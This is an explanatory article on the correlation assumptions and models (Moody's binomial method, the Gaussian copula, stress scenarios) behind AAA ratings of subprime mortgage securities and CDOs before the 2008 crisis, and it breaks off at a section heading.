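# Correlation assumptions behind the AAA ratings of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis

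## What were these securities, and what did a AAA rating on them say?

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) is a bond paid from a pool of home loans. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders and banks turned very large numbers of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records, into RMBS. They used pieces of those bonds to make another security, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO). Buyers of the safest pieces seldom looked at the underlying loans and relied instead on a letter grade from a credit rating agency, a company that publishes opinions on how likely a debt is to be paid. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the business. Their top grade was AAA, which Moody's writes as Aaa.

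Moody's alone rated 45,000 mortgage securities AAA between 2000 and 2007, according to the official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC, 2011). Around the time the commission reported, six American companies had a AAA rating. Risky loans could back so many AAA securities because each deal set the order in which investors would lose money, and because the rating agencies assumed that the loans would not all default together.

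### From a home loan to a CDO

A mortgage-backed security starts with a lender, called the originator, making a loan to a borrower. The originator sells the loan, along with many others, to an arranger, often an investment bank. The arranger sells the pool of loans to a trust, a separate legal entity that keeps the loans out of creditors' reach if the originator or the arranger goes bankrupt. The trust pays for the loans by selling bonds to investors. A servicer then collects the borrowers' monthly payments and passes them to the trust, and the investors bear the losses on the loans.

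*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) examines one such deal, GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2. Its $881.5 million of loans came from New Century Financial, the country's second-largest subprime lender in 2006. About 88% of the loans by value had interest rates that were fixed for two years and then floated.

The trust divided its bonds into ranked slices called tranches. Junior tranches take losses first, mezzanine tranches next and senior tranches last. A tranche's attachment point is the share of the pool that must be lost before that tranche starts to lose money. Grouped by S&P grade, the New Century deal looked like this at the outset (Moody's gave every slice the equivalent grade):

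| S&P grade | Share of the pool | Attachment point | Initial interest margin over LIBOR, a benchmark bank rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 79.35% | 20.65% | 0.07 to 0.24 points |
| AA+ to AA− | 9.20% | 11.45% | 0.30 to 0.32 points |
| A+ to A− | 4.90% | 6.55% | 0.35 to 0.46 points |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 3.45% | 3.10% | 0.90 to 2.05 points |
| BB+ and BB | 1.70% | 1.40% | 2.50 points |
| Unrated | 1.40% | 0% | none |

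The attachment points leave out the trust's surplus interest, which absorbed losses before any tranche did. The borrowers paid 8.30% a year on average, while interest on the bonds, servicing fees and a hedge against rate changes cost the trust 6.19%, leaving a surplus of 2.11% a year. Credit enhancement means everything that protects a tranche, including this surplus. Dealers estimated that, with this surplus, the average BBB− tranche of 2006 would lose its first dollar only when pool losses reached 9%, about twice what the junior tranches alone would have covered.

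Banks, insurers and pension funds bought the AAA tranches. A market participant quoted in MacKenzie's *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) said these were easy to sell "to people who don't want to think". Many of the buyers were foreign investors who, according to the FCIC's *The Mortgage Machine*, wanted something almost as safe as US government debt that paid slightly more. The BBB tranches were harder to sell. Their traditional buyers often ran their own default models, asked for the records of the individual loans, and could insist that the arranger change the pool before they would buy. The lender or arranger kept the lowest tranche or sold it to a hedge fund.

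An asset-backed security (ABS) is a bond paid from any pool of consumer or business debts, so an RMBS is one kind of ABS. An ABS CDO is a second pool, filled with tranches of ABS instead of loans, on which the arranger again sells ranked claims. By 2004, subprime RMBS commonly made up three-quarters or more of such a pool. Bankers built ABS CDOs largely because they had BBB tranches to sell and too few buyers. FCIC's *The CDO Machine* recounts one of them telling an industry conference, "So we created the investor." Before long, CDOs were buying virtually all the BBB tranches, and the investors who used to inspect the loans had dropped out.

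The commission traced an A-rated tranche of a Citigroup RMBS through this second stage. The tranche went into Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO that the Swiss bank UBS underwrote. Kleros III also bought junior tranches of many other mortgage securities and issued its own ranked bonds, backed by the whole collection. At least half of its bonds below AAA then went into other CDOs. A homeowner's monthly payment might therefore pass through a trust and two CDOs before it reached an investor.

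The banks that arranged CDOs, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, often kept the safest tranche. They sold other AAA tranches to investment vehicles that borrowed short-term to hold highly rated assets. For a regular fee, the insurer AIG promised to cover any losses for some holders. Other CDOs bought most of the mezzanine tranches, and hedge funds often bought the bottom tranche.

### How ranking claims creates safety

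*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the mechanism with two bonds. Each has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1. An issuer pools the bonds and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim bears the first dollar of loss, so it pays nothing if either bond defaults. The senior claim pays nothing only if both default.

The senior claim fails only if both bonds default, and the chance of that depends on how closely the defaults are linked as well as on each bond's 10% chance of default. If the bonds default independently, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always default together, the second bond gives no protection, and the senior claim fails 10% of the time, as often as either bond.

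Between those extremes the answer depends on the default correlation, the correlation between the two yes-or-no default events. Write *p* for each bond's default probability and ρ for the default correlation. Then

P(both default) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

A default correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%, nearly three times the figure for independent bonds. Nothing about either bond has changed.

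Correlation has the opposite effect on the junior claim, which fails 19% of the time if the bonds are independent and 10% of the time if they always default together. The two claims' failure probabilities always add up to 20%, because ranking the claims changes who bears the pool's losses but not their total. Correlation determines how much of the loss gets past the junior claim.

Fitch estimated the ten-year default probability of corporate bonds at 0.19% for AAA, 0.89% for AA, 3.74% for BBB and 10.18% for BB+, the highest speculative grade. If the 10% in the example is a ten-year figure, each bond is roughly a BB+. A senior claim that fails 1% of the time falls just short of AA, while the same claim on bonds that always default together is still a BB+.

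More bonds make the effect stronger. With three independent bonds and three ranked claims, the junior claim fails 27.1% of the time, the middle claim 2.8% and the senior claim 0.1%. The senior claim's failure rate is low enough for a AAA rating on Fitch's figures. Two-thirds of the money is now in claims that are safer than any of the bonds behind them.

The arranger can also pool junior claims and divide them again, which is what an ABS CDO does. Coval and colleagues take the junior claim from the two-bond pool, which fails 19% of the time, and pool it with an identical junior claim from another two-bond pool. A new senior claim on this pair fails only if both junior claims fail, which has a 3.6% probability if defaults are independent. Claims nearly twice as risky as the original bonds can thus back one that is much safer than those bonds. But the 3.6% figure is correct only if defaults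 are independent between the two pools as well as within each. If all four bonds default together, the new senior claim fails 10% of the time, as often as each original bond.

Securities firms made the same argument for real mortgage bonds, and the rating agencies agreed. They reasoned that BBB tranches from many deals would diversify one another, so if one went bad, the next had only a small chance of going bad at the same time. By that reasoning, a pool of BBB tranches could support a CDO that was mostly AAA.

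### What the letters stood for

The agencies measured slightly different things. An S&P rating expressed the likelihood of default, leaving out how much investors might recover afterwards. A Moody's rating was closer to expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the money lost in a default. Suppose two tranches each have a 1% chance of default, but one would lose a tenth of its value in a default and the other would lose all of it. They are equal on S&P's measure, but on Moody's their expected losses are 0.1% and 1%. Accounts of Fitch differ. MacKenzie groups it with S&P, while Ashcraft and Schuermann report that it took some account of recovery for structured products, the trade's name for pooled and tranched securities.

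The three rating agencies each used a single scale for all the debt they rated. S&P wrote in 2007 that its ratings were a uniform measure across all types of debt, and that a AAA securitized issue should have the same credit quality as a AAA corporate bond. Moody's had made a similar statement in 2004. The agencies also insisted that their grades only ranked debt from safer to riskier, but they published default rates for each grade, which made it natural for investors to read the grades as probabilities of default.

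Even taken as a probability, the same rating covered two different kinds of risk. A company's rating rests mostly on facts about that company, which can raise capital or change course when it gets into trouble. A mortgage pool is fixed. In a large pool, individual borrowers' problems average out, and the remaining risk comes from causes that affect all the loans at once, such as a national fall in house prices. Ashcraft and Schuermann conclude that a rating on such a pool is largely a forecast of economic conditions. Coval and colleagues point out that a structured security is therefore much less likely to survive a severe downturn than a corporate bond with the same rating. Defaults in a portfolio of AAA corporate bonds might be scattered over decades, while a portfolio of AAA mortgage tranches with the same average default rate could go years without a default and then have many at once.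 Structured securities did pay more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating, which Ashcraft and Schuermann say should have been a clue that the risks differed.

Past defaults were a poor check on the ratings, because defaults near the top of the scale are so rare. From 1983 to 2006, about seven in 10,000 issuers (0.07%) that Moody's rated Baa or better defaulted within a year. If eleven in 10,000 default one year, it is hard to tell from the count alone whether the ratings were wrong or the year was unlucky.

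### Why buyers relied on the grade

Many institutions could buy a security only if its rating met a legal or contractual requirement. MacKenzie cites a 2007 survey of fund managers in which 74% of the Americans and 78% of the Europeans had to follow a minimum-rating rule, and more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations referred to credit ratings. Regulators let banks hold much less capital against highly rated securities. Insurers and securities dealers had similar capital requirements, and pension funds had limits on what they could own.

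Securitization gave these investors a way around the limits. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) describes an investor who may hold only investment-grade debt, meaning debt rated BBB− or better. That investor cannot buy a company's B-rated loan, but can buy a AAA tranche of a pool made up entirely of B-rated loans, and will earn more on it than on a AAA corporate bond.

Regulation does not fully explain why investors wanted AAA in particular. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that the rules for money market funds would also have admitted AA+ and AA securities, and that default rates at the three grades hardly differ, yet arrangers produced far less of the lower two. They suggest that investors saw securities as either riskless or risky, and counted only AAA as riskless. MacKenzie's interviews fit that reading. The grade also saved buyers work, because they could compare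 a complicated tranche with a familiar bond of the same grade by checking which paid more, without understanding the model behind the tranche.

The arranger of a deal, not the investor, paid for the rating. S&P charged up to 0.12% of the amount issued for structured products, compared with up to 0.0425% for corporate bonds. By 2006, structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue.

### The size of the market

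Lenders made $190 billion of subprime mortgages in 2001 and $600 billion in 2006. Issuance of subprime RMBS rose faster, from $87 billion to $449 billion, and by 2006 roughly three-quarters of new subprime lending was going into securities. Around four-fifths of a typical subprime RMBS was rated AAA, so the New Century deal's proportions were ordinary.

New issues of ABS CDOs grew from a little over $20 billion in 2001 to $307.7 billion in 2006. Issuance of all CDOs, including those built on corporate loans and bonds, grew from $157.4 billion in 2004 to $551.7 billion in 2006. Despite their name, ABS CDOs held little except housing debt. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 of them from 2005 to 2007, all insured by one of two bond insurers, and found that on average 70% of the holdings were securities backed by home loans and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs backed by housing debt.

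By mid-2007, 37,000 structured issues in the United States alone had the top rating. Fitch estimated that roughly 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with under 1% of corporate issues.

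## How did the rating models turn default risks and correlation into a grade?

With two bonds, the default correlation determines the chance that both default. A CDO of 100 bonds contains 4,950 pairs, and even knowing the correlation for every pair is not enough to determine the chance that thirty or more default together, because different patterns of clustering can have the same pairwise correlations. The grade of a senior tranche depends on that chance, so the rating agencies needed a model to supply the rest of the distribution.

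The rating agencies used two main models for CDOs. Moody's introduced the binomial expansion technique in 1996, and all three agencies later adopted the Gaussian copula. In both models, analysts first converted the existing rating of each bond in the pool into a default probability. Any error in a mortgage bond's rating therefore affected the grade of the CDO that held it.

### Moody's binomial method

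Gary Witt joined the CDO group at Moody's in 2000 and was one of its managers in 2004 and 2005. His testimony to the FCIC, *Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt, 2010), explains the binomial method with a CDO that holds 100 BBB corporate bonds of $1 million each. Each bond has a 5% chance of default and, for simplicity, pays nothing if it defaults. The senior tranche has first claim on $70 million, so it loses money only if more than 30 bonds default.

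The defaults are correlated, so the analyst cannot treat them as 100 independent events. Moody's dealt with this by replacing the real pool with a smaller imaginary pool of bonds that do default independently. The number of bonds in the imaginary pool is the diversity score, *D*. If *D* is 10, each imaginary bond is worth $10 million, and the senior tranche loses money when four or more of them default. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly *j* defaults:

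P(*j*) = [*D*! / (*j*!(*D* − *j*)!)] × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*D* − *j*)

With ten bonds and *p* = 5%, there is a 59.9% chance of no defaults, 31.5% of one, 7.5% of two, 1.0% of three and about 0.1% of four or more. Witt puts the odds of four or more at about 1 in 900 and equates them with a rating of about Aa2, two steps below Aaa. (Witt added up rounded figures; the unrounded ones give 1 in 970.) If *D* is 20 for the same real bonds and tranche, each imaginary bond is worth $5 million and seven must default before the senior tranche loses anything. The odds of that are about 1 in 30,000, which is clearly Aaa.

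Moody's graded on expected loss, so the analyst then worked out how much the tranche would lose for every possible number of defaults, from none to *D*, multiplied each loss by its probability and added up the results. In the ten-bond case, four defaults cost the senior tranche $10 million, five cost it $20 million, and so on. The expected loss comes to about $11,000, or 0.016% of the tranche. Real deals also had recoveries on defaulted bonds and complicated rules for sharing out cash, so analysts repeated the calculation for about a hundred combinations of interest rates, default timing and early repayment, then used Moody's guidelines to turn the results into a rating.

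The result depended on the diversity score, *D*. For CDOs of corporate bonds, Moody's originally calculated it by counting the bonds in each industry, with each extra bond adding less than the first. One bond scored 1, two scored 1.5 and six scored 3. In *CDO rating methodology*, a Bank for International Settlements study, Fender and Kiff (2004) calculate that sixty equal bonds spread evenly over ten industries had a diversity score of 30, the same as if default correlation were 20% within each industry and zero between industries.

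Industry counts did not suit CDOs made of asset-backed securities, and in 2000 Moody's published a version with explicit default correlations. Gluck and Remeza (2000), in *Moody’s Approach to Rating Multisector CDOs*, chose *D* so that the imaginary pool had the same average default rate as the real one and the same standard deviation. Suppose the real pool has *n* equal bonds, each with default probability *p*, and the default correlation between every pair is ρ. The variance of the share that defaults is *p*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. For *D* independent bonds it is *p*(1 − *p*)/*D*. Setting the two equal gives

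*D* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

As *n* grows, *D* approaches 1/ρ. At a default correlation of 10%, the diversity score cannot exceed 10, however many bonds the manager buys. For the 100 bonds in the example, a score of 10 corresponds to a default correlation of about 9%, and a score of 20 to about 4%. Raising the correlation by those five percentage points changes the odds from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 970.

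The correlations in this formula covered only part of what could make bonds default together. Gluck and Remeza treated many sectors as uncorrelated, although they acknowledged that the overall economy linked them. Moody's allowed for the economy by raising the default probability instead. Analysts multiplied the pool's default probability by 1.5 when they tested a tranche for Aaa, and the multiplier fell to 1 for tranches graded B1 or lower. In the ten-bond example, this stress raises *p* from 5% to 7.5% and the chance that the senior tranche fails from 1 in 970 to about 1 in 220. Much of the protection against a general downturn therefore came from the multiplier rather than the diversity score.

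The imaginary pool also had fewer, larger assets than the real one. It matched the average and spread of the real pool's defaults, but not necessarily the extremes, where a senior tranche takes losses. The mismatch grew as CDO managers concentrated on mortgages. For mezzanine ABS CDOs, which held tranches rated around BBB, the average diversity score at Moody's fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004. Each imaginary default then removed a fourteenth of the pool, while the real pool often held more than a hundred securities. Witt thought the gap between the two was becoming too wide.

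Fender and Kiff compared the binomial formula with a simulation of sixty BB− bonds worth $600 million. The two methods agreed when defaults were independent. In their most correlated case, the simulation gave a senior tranche an expected loss 1.26 times the binomial figure when the tranche had $25 million of protection beneath it, and 4 times when it had $50 million. These figures exclude the 1.5 multiplier, which more than offset the difference in most of their cases.

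### The one-factor Gaussian copula

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. If an analyst knows each bond's default probability, the choice of copula determines the probability of every combination of defaults. The Gaussian copula takes its pattern of dependence from the multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to many variables. In *The Past as Prologue*, Heitfield (2009) describes the simplest version, in which one systematic factor links all the bonds.

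Each bond *i* has a hidden variable *Y*ᵢ that follows a standard normal distribution. For a company, *Y*ᵢ stands for the change in the value of its assets, and the company defaults when that value falls too low to cover its debts. A tranche of a mortgage bond has no such balance sheet, so there the variable is just a device for producing defaults with the chosen frequency and linkage. It has two parts:

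*Y*ᵢ = √ρ·*M* + √(1 − ρ)·*U*ᵢ

*M* is the systematic factor, which is the same for every bond, and *U*ᵢ covers whatever affects bond *i* alone. Both are standard normal and independent of each other. The asset correlation ρ is the correlation between the hidden variables *Y*ᵢ and *Y*ⱼ of any two bonds. Bond *i* defaults if *Y*ᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For *p* = 5%, the threshold is −1.645, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 5% of the time.

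For any given value of *M*, the remaining risks are independent, and each bond defaults with probability

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ·*M*) / √(1 − ρ) )

In a very large pool the individual risks average out, so this is also the share of the pool that defaults. A low value of *M*, which could represent a national fall in house prices, raises that share.

Suppose that *p* is 5% and that a tranche must survive everything except the worst one outcome in 1,000. That outcome corresponds to *M* = −3.09. At an asset correlation of 0.3, the top of the fraction is −1.645 + 0.548 × 3.09, or about 0.048. Dividing by √0.7 gives 0.057, and Φ(0.057) is 52%. The tranche must therefore survive the default of 52% of the pool. The same calculation at three asset correlations gives:

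| Asset correlation | Default rate in the median outcome | Default rate in the 1-in-1,000 outcome | Equivalent default correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 24% | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 52% | 9.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.01% | 99% | 47% |

The average default rate is 5% in every row. A higher correlation makes the typical outcome better and the rare bad outcome far worse, so a run of good years is no evidence that correlation is low. If defaulted bonds pay nothing, the default rate in the third column is also the attachment point that the AAA tranche needs. At a correlation of 0.8, almost none of the pool is left above that point to sell as AAA.

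The calculation also works in reverse. Heitfield gives the failure probability of a tranche with attachment point *C*, when each default costs a fraction *L* of the bond's value:

P(tranche fails) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ)·Φ⁻¹(*C*/*L*)) / √ρ )

A tranche that attaches at 30%, like the one in the binomial example, has a 1.4% chance of taking a loss, or about 1 in 70, when *p* = 5%, *L* = 1 and ρ = 0.3.

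Real pools held bonds with different ratings and sizes, and the agencies assigned different correlations to different pairs of bonds, so they could not rely on this formula. They used Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random outcomes and counts the results. In each run, the computer drew correlated normal variables, one for each bond. It recorded a default wherever the variable fell below the bond's threshold, then added up the losses after recoveries. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, report that S&P's program took about two and a half minutes to complete 100,000 runs on a personal computer.

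A tranche's default probability was the proportion of model runs in which losses passed its attachment point, and its expected loss, the measure Moody's used, was its average loss over all the runs. The choice of measure could change the grade. In one of Fender and Kiff's calculations, a senior tranche was AAA on expected loss but only A on default probability. Published ratings differed much less. A survey they cite found that agencies rating the same tranche differed on average by 0.15 of a rating step or less, although arrangers could have kept unfavourable ratings out of the sample by dropping the agency that gave them.

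Arrangers could usually work out a deal's grade before the agency issued it. Moody's published its CDO method, so an arranger could run the calculation, see how much protection the target grade required and set the tranche sizes accordingly. Witt says publishing the method kept analysts to consistent standards and let outsiders catch mistakes, but he concedes that issuers who know a method will design their deals to conform to it.

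### Asset correlation and default correlation

The binomial method uses default correlation, which is the correlation between the defaults themselves, while the copula uses asset correlation, which is the correlation between the hidden variables that trigger defaults.

To convert one into the other, the analyst first uses the bivariate normal distribution to find the probability that both hidden variables fall below their thresholds. With two bonds at *p* = 5% and an asset correlation of 0.3, that probability is 0.71%, compared with 0.25% for independent bonds. The default correlation then follows from the two-bond formula:

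Default correlation = [P(both default) − *p*²] / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = (0.0071 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 ≈ 0.098

The default correlation depends on the bonds' probability of default, *p*, as well as on their asset correlation. An asset correlation of 30% gives a default correlation of 4.6% for bonds with a 1% chance of default and 19.4% for bonds with a 50% chance.

Comparing an asset correlation directly with a default correlation can make the less strict assumption look stricter. For companies in the same industry, Moody's made the harsher assumption, although its figure was lower. Its original diversity score implied a default correlation of about 20%, while S&P assumed an asset correlation of 30%. For the BB− bonds in Fender and Kiff's pool, S&P's 30% is equivalent to a default correlation of only 7.6%, and the Moody's 20% is equivalent to an asset correlation of about 55%.

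The correlations that Moody's used for ABS CDOs before and after 2005 also differ in kind, since the earlier ones are default correlations and the later ones are asset correlations. Witt calls direct comparison meaningless and recommends comparing the expected losses that each set produces for the same tranche.

### From Vasicek to the rating agencies

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, developed the first of these models between 1987 and 1991. It grew out of his work for a firm that wanted banks to exchange some of their loans for shares in a larger, more varied pool. To set the terms of such an exchange, he needed to estimate the probability that many companies would default together. According to MacKenzie and Spears, he had almost no direct data on how companies' asset values moved together, so he chose the most familiar mathematical structure, the multivariate normal distribution.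 He found an exact solution only for a very large pool of similar loans, the case worked through above.

Banks did not take up the exchange, but Vasicek's derivation circulated privately. In 1997 J.P. Morgan released CreditMetrics, a system for measuring the risk of loan portfolios. It had the same structure, based on the normal distribution, but used simulation, so it could handle loans that differed from one another.

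Neither model used the word copula. David X. Li, who had trained as an actuary and statistician before working for Canadian banks, introduced copulas to credit modelling in papers of 1999 and 2000. Actuaries had used them to value annuities for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. Li treated a company's default like a death, so he could model when each company would default. Earlier models covered only whether a company would default within a fixed period. In Li's terms, CreditMetrics had already been using a Gaussian copula.

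The rating agencies mostly used the older single-period approach rather than Li's formula, which *Wired* magazine later blamed for the financial crisis. S&P switched to Li's formula only in December 2005, and Fitch reran its single-period model for each year of a deal's life.

According to MacKenzie, S&P adopted copula software in November 2001 (CDO Evaluator), Fitch in July 2003 (Vector) and Moody's in May 2004 (CDOROM). The first version of CDO Evaluator still set the correlation between companies in different industries to zero, and S&P continued to account for the state of the economy by raising default probabilities, with the largest increase for AAA ratings.

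Moody's at first restricted CDOROM to synthetic CDOs with fixed pools. A synthetic CDO takes on credit risk by selling insurance-like contracts on bonds instead of buying the bonds. For deals that owned their assets, fully simulating the payment rules could take hours, and arrangers often changed the structure during the rating. The binomial method was much quicker, and Moody's kept it for ABS CDOs until June 2005.

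Witt had proposed a different replacement, the "correlated binomial", in August 2004. It was still a simple formula, but it no longer assumed that the imaginary bonds were independent. It required all the bonds to be alike, a restriction that *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios*, by Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado, later relaxed. Moody's chose the copula for ABS CDOs instead. After September 2005 its analysts used Witt's formula on these deals only as a shortcut, setting the formula's inputs to reproduce the copula's results. The diversity score has survived for CDOs backed by corporate loans, where Creditflux's *Debt tranches and ratings*, an undated trade guide, describes it as part of Moody's method.

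### Thin tails

Witt objected that the Gaussian copula uses the multivariate normal distribution, whose thin tails assign very little probability to many extreme events happening together. The precise term for this kind of joint risk is tail dependence. For two bonds with the same default probability *p*, a copula has tail dependence if the chance that one defaults, given that the other has, approaches a positive number rather than zero as *p* approaches zero.

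The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence at any asset correlation below 1. This means that the chance of one bond defaulting if another does falls toward zero as *p*, the default probability of each bond, falls. At a correlation of 0.3, that chance is 14% when *p* is 5%, but 5.6% when *p* is 1% and 1.5% when *p* is 0.1%. Under a copula based on Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, the chance levels off at about 16% as *p* falls, given four degrees of freedom and the same correlation.

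A Gaussian copula can still produce mass defaults. At an asset correlation of 0.8, as the table showed, 99% of the pool defaults in the 1-in-1,000 outcome. But the model uses the same ρ for mild and extreme downturns. If assets become more closely linked in a crisis, a ρ that fits mild downturns will understate the losses in the crisis.

Witt was most worried about high-grade ABS CDOs, whose pools had average ratings between Aa2 and A2. The two-bond figures suggest this is because the default of one bond implies less about another when the bonds are safer, so the model comes closer to treating them as independent.

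For riskier, concentrated pools, though, the copula was stricter than the binomial method it replaced. In the earlier example of a tranche that attaches at 30%, suppose the pool is very large and its bonds each have a 5% chance of default. An asset correlation of 0.3 is then equivalent to a default correlation of 9.8%, which gives a diversity score of about 10. The tranche's odds of failure are 1 in 970 under the binomial method, or 1 in 220 with the Aaa stress, and about 1 in 70 under the copula. Before the stress, both models have the same average default rate and pairwise correlation. Their results differ because the loss distribution for ten independent bonds has an even thinner tail than the Gaussian copula's.

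Witt found the same pattern in a pool with a diversity score of 10, a default probability of 3.5% and a 30% recovery rate:

| Protection beneath the tranche | Expected loss, copula | Expected loss, binomial with stress |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.0191% | 0.0200% |
| 20% | 0.0148% | 0.0123% |
| 21% | 0.0113% | 0.0050% |
| 22% | 0.0087% | 0.0044% |
| 23% | 0.0067% | 0.0037% |

With 19% of the pool beneath the tranche, the copula and binomial methods give almost the same expected loss. From 21% upward, where the Aaa stress applies, the copula's figure is roughly twice the binomial one. The tranche's expected loss under the copula with 23% beneath it is still higher than under the binomial method with 21%, so an arranger would have needed more protection to earn the same grade under the copula.

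Witt had a reason to stress this result, since he was answering a news article that accused Moody's of lowering its standards. Fender and Kiff, who had no such stake, found that the stressed binomial method was usually harsher. But their pool was spread over ten industries, and its diversity score ranged from 18 to 60, depending on the correlation assumption. All of these scores were above the 2004 average of 14 for mezzanine ABS CDOs. Witt's pool had a score of 10, which was below that average, but mezzanine ABS CDOs were becoming more concentrated. Both findings can be right, and Witt's is probably the better guide to mezzanine ABS CDOs filled with mortgage bonds.

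High-grade ABS CDOs are harder to judge. Witt thinks the copula may have lowered Moody's standards for them, but he gives no figures and notes that other changes made in June 2005 may have offset the effect. High-grade deals were a minority of ABS CDOs, and the mezzanine deals performed worst. In hindsight, Witt thought the correlations had been too low under both methods.

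## How did the agencies grade the mortgage bonds themselves?

A separate group of analysts at each agency produced the mortgage-bond ratings that went into the ABS CDO models. Almost none of their mathematics dealt with correlation, and MacKenzie found that they treated mortgage defaults as statistically independent. They knew that a bad recession would make many borrowers default at once, and they allowed for this by working out whether a tranche would survive a specified disaster.

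### From loan records to a required level of protection

When S&P began rating securitizations in 1978 and Moody's in 1983, their analysts compared each pool as a whole with a benchmark pool. The riskier the pool, the more credit enhancement it needed to reach a given grade. From the mid-1990s the agencies added models that assessed each loan separately: Levels at S&P, Mortgage Metrics at Moody's and Resilogic at Fitch.

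These models were logistic regressions or hazard models. A logistic regression turns facts about a loan into a probability of default:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …))

The *x*'s are facts such as the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the house) and the borrower's FICO score (a common American measure of creditworthiness). The *b*'s are weights that modellers estimated from records of past loans. A hazard model is similar but gives the chance of default in each month, if the borrower has not already defaulted or repaid.

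S&P's analysts used these probabilities as relative figures, to measure how much riskier a pool was than a benchmark pool of prime mortgages (loans to borrowers with good credit). They then applied the result to a stress scenario, a set of severe conditions that a tranche had to survive to earn a given grade.

S&P based its AAA scenario on the Great Depression, when nearly 10% of American homes were in foreclosure at the worst point. In MacKenzie's illustration, 10% of the loans in the benchmark prime pool default in this scenario. The same scenario might produce 40% defaults in a pool of subprime loans that were large relative to the value of the houses and made with little proof of income. A AAA tranche backed by that pool would have to withstand those defaults.

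The analysts next converted defaults into losses. A lender recovers some of its money by selling the house, and S&P assumed it would recover less in the harsher scenarios because house prices would be lower. If the average defaulted loan lost half its balance, to use a round number, a 40% default rate would cost the pool 20% of its balance, so the AAA tranche would need 20% credit enhancement. The AAA tranches of the New Century deal attached at 20.65%, with the surplus interest as extra protection.

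Surplus interest helps investors only if enough of it arrives in time to cover the losses, so the analysts also simulated the deal's payments under stress, following its payment rules. The result depended on interest rates, because most subprime loans had a fixed rate at first while the bonds' rates floated with LIBOR. A rise in LIBOR reduced the surplus unless the trust had hedged against it. Three-month LIBOR went from 1% at the start of 2004 to 4.5% at the end of 2005. According to Witt, who relied on press reports and what other people in the market had told him, S&P did not update its interest-rate assumptions until the middle of 2005 and gave mezzanine RMBS higher ratings than Moody's did before then.

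To account for local slumps, the agencies required more credit enhancement for pools concentrated in one region. Large subprime lenders operated nationally, so they could avoid this requirement by spreading their pools across the country. A slump in one city would do little damage to a pool like that, but a national slump would damage all such pools at once.

### Conditional independence

One of MacKenzie's interviewees called the assumption behind this method "conditional independence". Once an analyst has fixed the state of the economy, the remaining causes of default are personal, such as illness or divorce, and the analyst can reasonably treat them as independent.

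Let *S* be the state of the economy and *q*(*s*) the chance that each loan defaults when that state is *s*. As in the copula model, individual bad luck averages out in a large pool. With 4,000 similar loans and *q* = 40%, the standard deviation of the default rate is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/4,000), or only 0.8 percentage points. The default rate is therefore almost exactly *q*(*s*), and

P(tranche fails) ≈ P(*q*(*S*) × *L* > *C*)

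where *L* is again the fraction lost on each default and *C* the attachment point. The result depends on how high the default rate goes in bad times, and how often such times come.

Suppose 10% of the loans default on average, across all states of the economy. If defaults were unconditionally independent, the default rate in the worst outcome in 1,000 would be about 11.5%. In the AAA scenario, it is 40%. The gap between the two rates amounts to an assumption about how correlated defaults are, although nobody specified a correlation.

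The one-factor copula has the same structure, with the systematic factor *M* in place of *S*, so the scenario implies an asset correlation. If the average default rate is 10% and the AAA scenario is a 1-in-1,000 event, a stressed default rate of 40% implies an asset correlation of about 0.11. If the average is 20%, the same stressed rate implies a correlation of about 0.04. An analyst who raised the average default rate but kept the same AAA scenario was therefore assuming less correlation than before, and might not have noticed.

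The translation also requires an estimate of how likely the scenario is, which is not part of the scenario. Two analysts who agreed that 40% of the loans would default in another Depression would demand the same credit enhancement, even if one put the chance of such a Depression at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 50.

### How Moody's set its AAA level

From 2005, Roger Stein led the Moody's team that developed M3 Subprime, a new model for subprime RMBS. He described it to FCIC staff in May 2010. For each pool, the model generated 1,250 economic scenarios and estimated the losses in each. Moody's took the highest of the 1,250 losses and multiplied it by more than two. A pool that lost 8% in its worst scenario would therefore need more than 16% credit enhancement for Aaa, before analysts adjusted for things such as servicer quality and ran the payment rules.

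Moody's chose the factor so that the results for a set of representative pools matched the losses its analysts thought appropriate. Stein said the historical data "provided no guidance in this regard". Because the factor was greater than two, more than half of the protection the model required for Aaa came from this judgement.

The team also adjusted the ordinary scenarios, because the analysts thought even the average losses estimated from past data were too low. For example, they assumed that fewer borrowers would repay early and that rising house prices would speed up repayment less. A repaid loan cannot default, so assuming slower repayment increased the predicted defaults.

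The FCIC's interviewer asked why Moody's needed a model if its analysts' beliefs determined the answer. Stein replied that past data were a good guide to how repayments, defaults and losses affected one another, but that the levels in those data were probably too optimistic. The model also let Moody's rank deals consistently. His case for overriding the data is partly convincing, since the data alone would have led to less protection. But overriding the data made the Aaa level depend on what a group of experts could imagine in 2005 and 2006, and they could not have used the data to check whether they were too optimistic themselves.

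### A record from years of rising prices

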